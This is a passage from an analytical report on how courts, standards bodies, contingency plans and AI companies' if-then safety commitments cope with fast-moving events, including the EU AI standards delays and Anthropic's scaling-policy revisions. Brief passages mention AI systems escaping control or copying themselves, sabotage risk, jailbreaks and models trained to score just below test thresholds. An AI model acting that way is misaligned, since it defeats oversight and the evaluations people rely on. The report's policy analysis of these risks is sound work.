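On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

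### What temporary orders can do

Temporary orders like Lin's partly make up for courts being slower than the executive. Before granting one, an American judge considers who is likely to win, what harm would be hard to undo and what the public interest requires. Like the German judges in the heating-law case, the judge has to compare the harm of wrongly granting an order with the harm of wrongly refusing one.

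The comparison can favor either side. Less than two weeks after Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called "financial harm to a single private company," as quoted by MeriTalk, against interference with how the military buys AI during a war, and sided with the government. That judgment about which mistake would be worse is defensible, but it let the label take full effect for more than five months before the court decided whether the label was lawful.

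A temporary order also can't fully protect a company whose customers are nervous. After Lin's order, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Companies said they would stop using Claude in government work to avoid trouble while the government appealed, as Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported. The government conceded in March that Hegseth's first directive, which told contractors not to do business with Anthropic, had "no legal effect", according to Law & Crime, but a contractor that had already cancelled a deal because of it might not have come back.

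In both courts, the final ruling favored the same side as the temporary one. The judges may have been right the first time, or they may have become attached to a view they formed in a hurry.

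## Can standards committees keep up with AI?

A standards committee has fewer ways to hurry than a parliament or a court because it has to satisfy nearly everyone who takes part. A parliament can end an argument with a majority vote, and a judge with a ruling.

A technical standard is a written specification, such as how to test whether a ladder will hold a person's weight. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC are two of Europe's official standards bodies, and their members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. A working group of experts writes a draft, and a "mirror committee" in each country studies it and agrees on comments. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through their national organisation and the national organisations vote. The working group answers the comments and revises the text. The national organisations then accept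 or reject the final version in a Formal Vote, and CEN or CENELEC publishes it if they accept it. Throughout, the group looks for consensus, which means it has to deal with serious objections, though some members may stay unhappy.

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, but companies still need to know how to measure accuracy. Few legislators could write such a test, and none would want to amend the Act each time a better one was developed.

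A "harmonised" standard is one that the European Commission requested. Once the Commission approves the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. A company may prove compliance another way, but that is more work and less certain to succeed. So the people who write the standard decide much of what the law demands in practice.

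### Money slows committees down

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards the internet runs on, took longer and longer to agree on them between 1993 and 2003. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) links this slowdown to conflicts over who would gain, which arose as the internet rapidly became commercial.

Suppose a company would have to spend €10 million redesigning its product if a rival's design became the standard, and each month without a standard costs it €500,000. If it expects to win by holding out, it will accept up to 20 months of delay. Its rival may reason the same way, even though both would prefer either design to having no standard. An academic with no product has no redesign to pay for, and so can concede immediately.

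The Task Force also publishes documents that are not standards, which companies have less reason to fight over. Simcoe compared the two and found that commercial participation was associated with delays for standards but not for the other documents. This makes it less likely that increasingly complicated technology caused the whole slowdown.

### Europe's late AI standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. They gave the job to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, which would have given companies sixteen months to prepare before most of the duties for high-risk AI applied.

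By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. European Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that CEN-CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which left ten weeks to finish standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. It is hard to see what this deadline was meant to achieve, and CEN and CENELEC missed it too.

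JTC 21's own explanation, in a presentation to national governments that September, was that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The committee was also large, with more than 300 experts from 24 countries at its May 2025 meeting and over 1,000 more in the national mirror committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Galisai (2026) adds that AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random and depends on data, it changes over its lifetime, and methods for evaluating it are immature.

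JTC 21 could not borrow a finished standard for quality management either. The Commission examined an international one and rejected it because it rested on a different idea of risk. Because the delay had so many other causes, the JTC 21 case does not clearly confirm Simcoe's theory, though the companies involved certainly have a lot to gain or lose.

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards, which oversee all of CEN and CENELEC's standards work, postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they approved two shortcuts. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and if a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these shortcuts as exceptional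 and temporary. The Boards aimed to have the standards by the end of 2026.

The people leading work on several of the standards asked the boards to restore the consensus process. They objected that handpicked drafters broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The committee's chair responded with a plan for carrying out the decision that took the experts' concerns into account, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in the committee.)

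### The law waits for the committee

The EU then postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) dates to 29 May 2026. The law gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The start date for duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

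The duties could have applied even without the standards, since companies don't have to use standards to comply. The Commission also had the power to write its own "common specifications", but it told the Ombudsman it was not planning to. Without standards or specifications, thousands of companies would have had to guess what counted as compliance, and small ones would probably have found that hardest. Voters can hold the elected politicians who approved the postponement to account, but they cannot remove the private organisations whose delay the politicians were responding to.

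The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was almost 41 months after the first request for standards, slightly longer than the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force. The other standards were still in development in October. The German standards organisation was taking comments on the risk-management draft until 11 November (DIN, 2026).

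A test of accuracy or robustness could go out of date much sooner than rules on how a company checks its own work. Galisai suggests that general standards set out the process a company must follow and the evidence it must keep, while separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. This might help because a committee could then revise a threshold without reopening everything else.

None of this covers the models that are improving fastest. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can follow a code of practice instead, but they are presumed to comply with the law only if they follow a harmonised standard.

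### Who lost a say

Under the normal procedure, a national organisation that spots a fault can raise it in the enquiry, see how the working group responds, and vote against the final text if the response is poor. Without a Formal Vote, it has to decide whether to oppose the text during the enquiry, before it knows how its comments will be handled. CEN-CENELEC said that when it skips the vote, it will deal with the comments in the standard's next version. A good objection would then improve a later edition while companies followed the faulty one. Everyone can still take part in the enquiry, but they have much less power to change the text.

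Experts outside the small drafting group also lost influence over the six delayed drafts. They would see each one "for information and final comments" after the main choices had been made. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note on the dispute, the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which consensus was proving most difficult. A small group can finish such drafts faster, partly because it includes fewer of the people who disagree.

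A shorter standards process could help smaller groups as well as big companies, if it kept the stages at which those groups can change the text. In its evaluation of the standards system, the Commission found that groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment struggle to take part, mainly because the process is so long and participation costs so much. A company can pay someone to attend meetings for five years, while a consumer group may manage only one or two years.

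Outsiders can't easily tell who had the most influence. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted represented companies or consultancies. The Commission pointed instead to the committee's questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may classify people differently, and the public can't check either, because the membership list gives no employers and CEN-CENELEC keeps its working documents confidential.

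The Commission defends this secrecy by arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it, and that disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. But once the standard has legal effect, it is too late to influence the text. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition remained an important open issue. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

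### Six thousand pages in five months

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a fast track for decades that lets an outside body submit a finished standard for national organisations to vote on without first drafting it together. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International used this route for Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft Word's .docx documents. The result mattered because a rival format was already an ISO standard and some governments wanted to use only open formats.

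The specification ran to about 6,000 pages, and the national organisations had five months for the main review. A reader would have had to cover 40 pages every day to finish in time. In Sweden, around twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result after finding that one company had voted twice.

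The format failed its first international ballot, which closed in September 2007. Only 53 percent of the countries taking full part in the committee voted yes, short of the required two thirds. The ballot also produced 3,522 comments, many of them duplicates. Ecma grouped the comments and wrote about a thousand responses. Delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to consider the responses and had five days, or roughly two minutes for each one. They discussed a minority of the responses and settled most of the rest in a single written ballot.

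The countries could then change their votes, and this time 75 percent of the full participants approved. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against how the process was run. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, rejected all four appeals in August and published the standard in November 2008.

The comments did improve the text, leading to a cleaner "strict" version of the format, separate from a "transitional" one that kept old quirks for existing documents. But Office 2010 still could not save files in the strict version, and Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, publicly criticised Microsoft for it. Because the process was rushed, thousands of objections arrived at once, when nobody had time to discuss them. Haste doesn't explain everything that went wrong, though, since a slower process might have drawn just as much lobbying. JTC 21's shortcuts are milder,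 because a broad committee had worked on its drafts for years before the small group took over.

### Cryptography that was ready early

Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2016, long before anyone could build such a machine, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 for the first round. NIST ran a public contest and made the final choice itself, so it didn't need a consensus. It still took almost eight years to publish the first three standards, which came out in August 2024.

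Cryptographers spent much of that time trying to break one another's proposals. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another scheme still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had had to choose after two years, it might have picked one of these schemes.

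NIST designed its new standards with quantum computers in mind, but they also turned out to be useful when AI found weaknesses in older cryptography. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the new NIST standards, so nobody had to start an eight-year search for replacements. That was partly luck, and AI may yet find flaws in the newer mathematics.

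But adoption had lagged. More than two years after NIST published the standards, Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished switching to them, and both companies moved their deadlines up to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

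By October 2025, most human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's data, already used post-quantum encryption, because a few browser makers could turn it on for everyone. The digital signatures that prove a website or software update is genuine are harder to replace, because browsers, servers and the authorities that issue certificates all have to change together. NIST can publish a signature standard but can't make a bank or hospital install it.

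## Do contingency plans agreed in advance work?

A contingency plan lets an institution deliberate before a decision becomes urgent, as NIST did by starting early on new cryptography. When consequences arrive faster, even an unreliable plan can be worth following.

The Covid pandemic and the bank failures of March 2023 are two well-documented tests of contingency plans. In both, officials dropped much of what they had planned, though some of the preparation still helped.

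### The parts of a plan

Suppose a town plans for floods. Somebody watches an indicator, in this case a river gauge. The trigger is a water level of four metres, the prepared action is to evacuate the riverside streets by bus, and the mayor has the authority to order it. The town also needs rehearsals to find out whether the plan works, and an expiry date by which it must review the plan or stop relying on it.

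Each part can fail while the others are sound. The gauge may respond too slowly, or the road may already be flooded by the time it reads four metres. The buses may be out on school runs, or the mayor may be abroad with no deputy. A rehearsal may reveal these problems without anyone fixing them. After ten years, the plan may send people to a shelter that has closed.

American bank regulators have to step in when a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below set levels. But capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of this in 2011 and suggested extra triggers based on unsafe practices. GAO's *2023 Failed Banks* (2023) reports that the regulators raised some of the capital levels but never added the other triggers.

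Authority was unclear at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. Its draft procedures created a key role, Executive Lead, without settling who would appoint that person. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, reports that some staff were unsure during the 2023 failures who held the role and what that person could decide.

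### Britain's influenza plan

When Covid arrived, Britain's only national plan for a pandemic was an influenza strategy from 2011. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the strategy's main fault was the response it set out. Officials assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die, or about 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. They planned to cope with deaths on this scale rather than prevent them, because they thought a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain. Under the strategy, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and rely mostly on voluntary compliance.

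In March 2020 the government instead ordered people to stay at home. It dropped the strategy rather than adapting it, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, later called the strategy "woefully inadequate". The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that officials had no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear idea of what it would achieve. They therefore had to work out the most drastic measure of the pandemic while it was under way.

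In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, in which more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing the response to an imaginary influenza pandemic. They concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". But the exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary outbreak, so nobody practised stopping a virus early. Participants also tended to rely on their memories of the 2009 swine flu rather than on the written plans.

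Ministers discussed the results in February 2017 and asked for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission. The board that officials set up the next month left that work out of its plan. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board itself did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when many of the staff were preparing for Britain to leave the EU without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Brexit doesn't fully explain the delay, because the board had planned to finish in 2018 and was already late.

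The inquiry believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons of its exercises. That is probably true of social care, whose weaknesses Exercise Cygnus had exposed. It is less clear that those lessons would have helped ministers decide on a lockdown, since no British exercise had tested one. South Korea did better partly because, after its 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it had built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing.

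### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in readiness for epidemics. Both then had many Covid deaths. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were more closely linked to trust in government and in other people.

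The scores may still have some value. Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, once the comparison accounted for older populations and uncounted deaths. Poor countries often have young populations and incomplete records, which can make them look more successful than they were. Even so, a score doesn't show whether a government has prepared the right action. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry points out that Britain was prepared, but only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

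### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring large banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. These explain how the authorities could sell or wind up the bank without wider damage.

The FDIC had imagined a large regional bank failing over about eighteen months. It expected to keep the bank on a watch list for the first nine months, monitor it more closely for the next six, and spend the last three preparing to take over. Silicon Valley Bank was on the watch list for 323 days and never moved to the closer monitoring stage, which left the FDIC one day to prepare.

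| March 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9th, evening | The Federal Reserve warns the FDIC that the bank may fail |
| Friday 10th, 11:15 a.m. | California's regulator closes the bank, and the FDIC moves the insured deposits to a new one |
| Saturday 11th, 8:15 p.m. | The FDIC starts looking for a buyer |
| Sunday 12th, afternoon | Three bids arrive, but none meets the legal limit on what the rescue may cost the insurance fund |
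| Sunday 12th, 5:56 p.m. | The Treasury secretary approves an exception that lets the FDIC protect all deposits, including uninsured ones |
| Monday 13th | A temporary "bridge bank" run by the FDIC opens, and the Treasury notifies Congress |

Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first living will on 1 December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed. GAO reports that the plan named no possible buyers and left out how much cash the bank would need. The FDIC division that deals with failed banks got access to the plan only on 9 March, so it can't have guided the division much. The FDIC was partly to blame for the late filing because it had suspended the requirement in 2018 while it reconsidered the rules. Its Office of Inspector General thinks the bank would otherwise have filed in 2019. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, had not yet been required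 to file a plan.

The FDIC's own procedures weren't ready either. They still had 35 gaps that staff had marked as high priority. Many of the people handling the failures didn't know these procedures and used the ones for smaller banks.

General preparations were more useful than the plan for Silicon Valley Bank itself. The FDIC already had legal templates for bridge banks and a scheme for finding people to run them, so it could set up two over the weekend. It set itself back somewhat by first separating Silicon Valley Bank's insured deposits from the rest. One interviewee told S&P Global (2023) that this left the resulting bridge bank in a messier position than Signature's, which the FDIC created as soon as Signature failed.

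The inspector general judged the FDIC against its own framework for crisis readiness, and recommended better guidance, more training and more joint exercises. These recommendations are reasonable, but it is hard to know how much difference they would have made. Even a finished plan would have assumed months of preparation unless someone had foreseen that customers could withdraw a bank's deposits in a day.

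### Credit Suisse

Swiss authorities had a finished plan for Credit Suisse and chose not to use it. Customers had been withdrawing money from the bank since October 2022, and a second run began on Wednesday 15 March 2023. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had been working on the plan with foreign regulators since the summer of 2022. It was a "bail-in" that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion francs of the bank's debt into new shares.

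By the morning of Saturday 18 March, the foreign regulators had near-final documents. FINMA could have carried out the bail-in on Sunday and reopened the bank on Monday, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) by the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries that wrote the international standards for such plans. Instead, Credit Suisse agreed on Sunday to merge with its rival UBS. The government issued an emergency decree that removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal, and it guaranteed up to nine billion francs of UBS's possible losses.

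The authorities doubted that a bail-in would restore customers' confidence. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements that Sunday, but it was running out of cash because people no longer trusted it, and more capital might not have changed their minds. FINMA had not prepared to sell the whole bank as part of a resolution because the bank seemed too large and complex, so the authorities had to arrange the sale outside the plan. Even the bail-in would have needed emergency legislation to provide enough cash.

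The Financial Stability Board concludes that its framework is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative. The Board has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though foreign regulators also said they were ready to support the bail-in. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability was less sure, writing that the rescue raised questions about whether the rules for such banks were viable. A bail-in might have worked, but nobody has tried one on a bank of this size.

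### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The organisations that wrote them had little relevant experience and no good reason to think the plans would work. Clarke called them "fantasy documents", whose main use was to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control. Such plans can do harm by leading people to accept risks they would otherwise have refused.

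Some of the later evidence fits this description well. Hancock was reassured to hear that a board was following up on Cygnus, although the board was falling behind. FINMA gave Credit Suisse full marks for resolution planning months before its rescue, as Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported. FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023) came out after the rescue but covers only 2022, so it doesn't take the rescue into account.

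The usual reply is that planning is valuable even if nobody follows the plan. Swissinfo quoted FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, as arguing that the preparations gave the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago". The authorities had valued the bank twice and knew whom to call abroad. A fallback may also have helped them bargain with UBS, which would have been in a stronger position if the only alternative had been a disorderly collapse.

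Britain's preparations for a no-deal Brexit also support the reply. They took staff away from pandemic planning, but they gave the government about 15,000 new recruits it could redeploy, larger stocks of critical medicines and better knowledge of supply chains. One former minister told the inquiry that this had made the country "match fit" for Covid. That seems too generous given how much pandemic work had stopped, but the country did have the extra staff and medicines.

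Clarke's critique is therefore strongest against plans that exist only on paper. The preparations that helped, such as trained staff, laboratories and legal templates, were mostly ones that could be used in a different emergency. A written plan is still useful for identifying which of these are missing, if somebody then pays for them.

### Plans for AI emergencies

China has begun to treat AI as a possible source of disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI, which sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

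These measures deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025, proposes extending them to catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. The later version, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), recommends the following measures.

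| Phase | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Developers decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability will require, and set up channels for reporting incidents to the government |
| Early warning | Developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while firms that rent out computing power look for AI systems copying themselves without permission |
| Response | Developers fix the fault, restrict or suspend the model, and report the incident |
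| Recovery | Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents and near misses |

The proposal is most developed on indicators and triggers, which depend largely on company commitments. It is less developed on authority and doesn't settle who may suspend a model if the developer refuses, though some governments are considering legal powers to do that. Suspension also works only while the developer controls access, so it would do little about copies of an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits dangers that people can foresee and measure. The British strategy had a similar weakness, because officials had prepared for an influenza pandemic but faced one caused by a coronavirus.

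A small emergency in early 2026 gives some idea of how the Chinese system reacts. An open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity response centre warned that it might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. The authorities acted fast, but organisations could simply stop using the software.

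A government also has to hear about an AI emergency in time. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Seventy-two hours is about as long as American officials had between the first warning about Silicon Valley Bank and the decision to protect its depositors.

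Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency, but they describe no results from one. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA held two such exercises on AI in 2024 and used them to develop a playbook, published in January 2025, that helps companies and agencies share information about cyberattacks involving AI. Taking part is voluntary, and the playbook isn't a plan for stopping a dangerous model. Outsiders would need a frank account of what went wrong in a rehearsal, like the one the Cygnus report gave for influenza, to judge whether a government could stop such a model.

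### Who has seen the plan?

Officials write most contingency plans, often in secret, so the people who have to carry them out or approve them may see them very late. The association representing English and Welsh councils obtained the report on the Cygnus exercise only in 2020, after another body went to court. Private care homes could not learn from the exercise either, although it had shown that hospitals planned to move patients into social care.

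Follow-up work on Cygnus included an emergency bill, and by 21 January 2020 officials had a version called the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (UK government, 2020). Two months later, Parliament rushed through the Coronavirus Act. Both texts provide for the emergency registration of nurses and other health workers, so officials probably reused some of the draft. If ministers had published the draft a year earlier, members could have debated it for months and then passed an amended version within days when they needed it.

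A legislature could approve the main parts of a plan in advance: which actions officials may take, on what conditions and on whose orders. Members would then deliberate while they could still change something. But if they approve vague powers for an emergency they can't picture, ministers could end up with almost unlimited discretion. An expiry date would help, because members would have to review the plan once they knew more. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry supports expiry dates for important planning documents, which might have forced a proper review of the 2011 strategy.

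Publishing the triggers would let outsiders check whether officials acted when they had promised to. But if a regulator announced that a bank was on its watch list, customers might start the run that the regulator feared. The regulator can avoid this by publishing the rule but not the names of the banks. Publishing the exact test for an AI model might also lead its developer to train the model to score just below the threshold, so a regulator may have to publish the capability that concerns it and keep some of the test questions secret.

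Officials should also have to report after they use a plan or depart from it. American law requires GAO to review every use of the exception that protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors. GAO published a preliminary account within two months and a longer review later. In Switzerland, a parliamentary committee reported on Credit Suisse at the end of 2024, long after shareholders had lost their right to vote on the merger. The committee mainly blamed the bank's managers but thought the authorities should have been more alert (Wenger 2025, *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*).

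Reports on rehearsals can be published early enough to affect the response to a real emergency. The British inquiry recommends that governments hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. They would have to publish the findings within three months and a plan for acting on them within six, except where national security prevents it. Under that rule, the Cygnus findings would have come out by January 2017, and opposition politicians could have spent three years asking ministers why most of the work wasn't done.

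## Do if-then safety commitments hold when the condition is met?

An AI company that makes an if-then commitment writes a contingency plan that may be expensive to carry out. The company usually also runs the tests and judges the results, and it can rewrite the plan. These commitments required little of companies while no model came close to the capabilities they covered. Since 2025, models have come close to meeting several of the conditions, and Anthropic has declared one met.

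### Capability, test, safeguard, delay

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An AI developer names a dangerous capability, or tripwire, and the safeguards it would require, then tests its models to see how close they are to having that capability. If a model reaches the tripwire before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays the model's release and, if necessary, its development.

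Karnofsky's main example is a model that could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model to users only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get that help. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model.

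Ideally, researchers would give amateurs the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with amateurs who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could have volunteers do equally difficult laboratory work on something harmless. This is slow and expensive, and most developers in 2024 relied on quick tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails those tests is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

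In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six tripwires, including a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. He argued that a tripwire makes sense only for a danger that is hard to guard against, since developers can adopt easy safeguards straight away. The damage must also be very large even after people respond to the first incidents. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their fraud detection before losses grew too large.

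Like other contingency plans, if-then commitments let people do most of their arguing before the condition is met. People who expect a capability next year can agree on a commitment with people who think it will never arrive, because the sceptics expect to have to do little more than some testing. Developers can also start work on the safeguards early. When the capability arrives, people should only have to decide whether a particular model has it.

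### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safeguards.

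The promise seems to have held the first time it mattered. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, it had developed classifiers that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it applied the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

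But Anthropic also changed its standards as it approached them. Its first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it no longer thought the ability needed ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that its security protect against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. That may be right, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a company that narrows a standard just as it has to meet it.

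### What version 3 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching a harder threshold, for models that could do much of its research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said in its policy change log that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released its previous model.

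Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do on its own. It dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

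Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a RAND report had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

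Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a commenter on this defence at LessWrong, a discussion forum, recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter considered it a massive change to replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one.

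Both sides have a point. Anthropic announced the change before it reached the higher safety levels, so it did not secretly break a promise whose condition had been met. But people make precommitments because they expect to be tempted to break them later. Anthropic had known since 2023 that rivals might not follow and that later safeguards might be beyond one company. If those were good reasons to drop the promise in 2026, Anthropic already had good reason to make a narrower one at the start.

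### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration.

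Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, making the improvement 81-fold (9 × 9).

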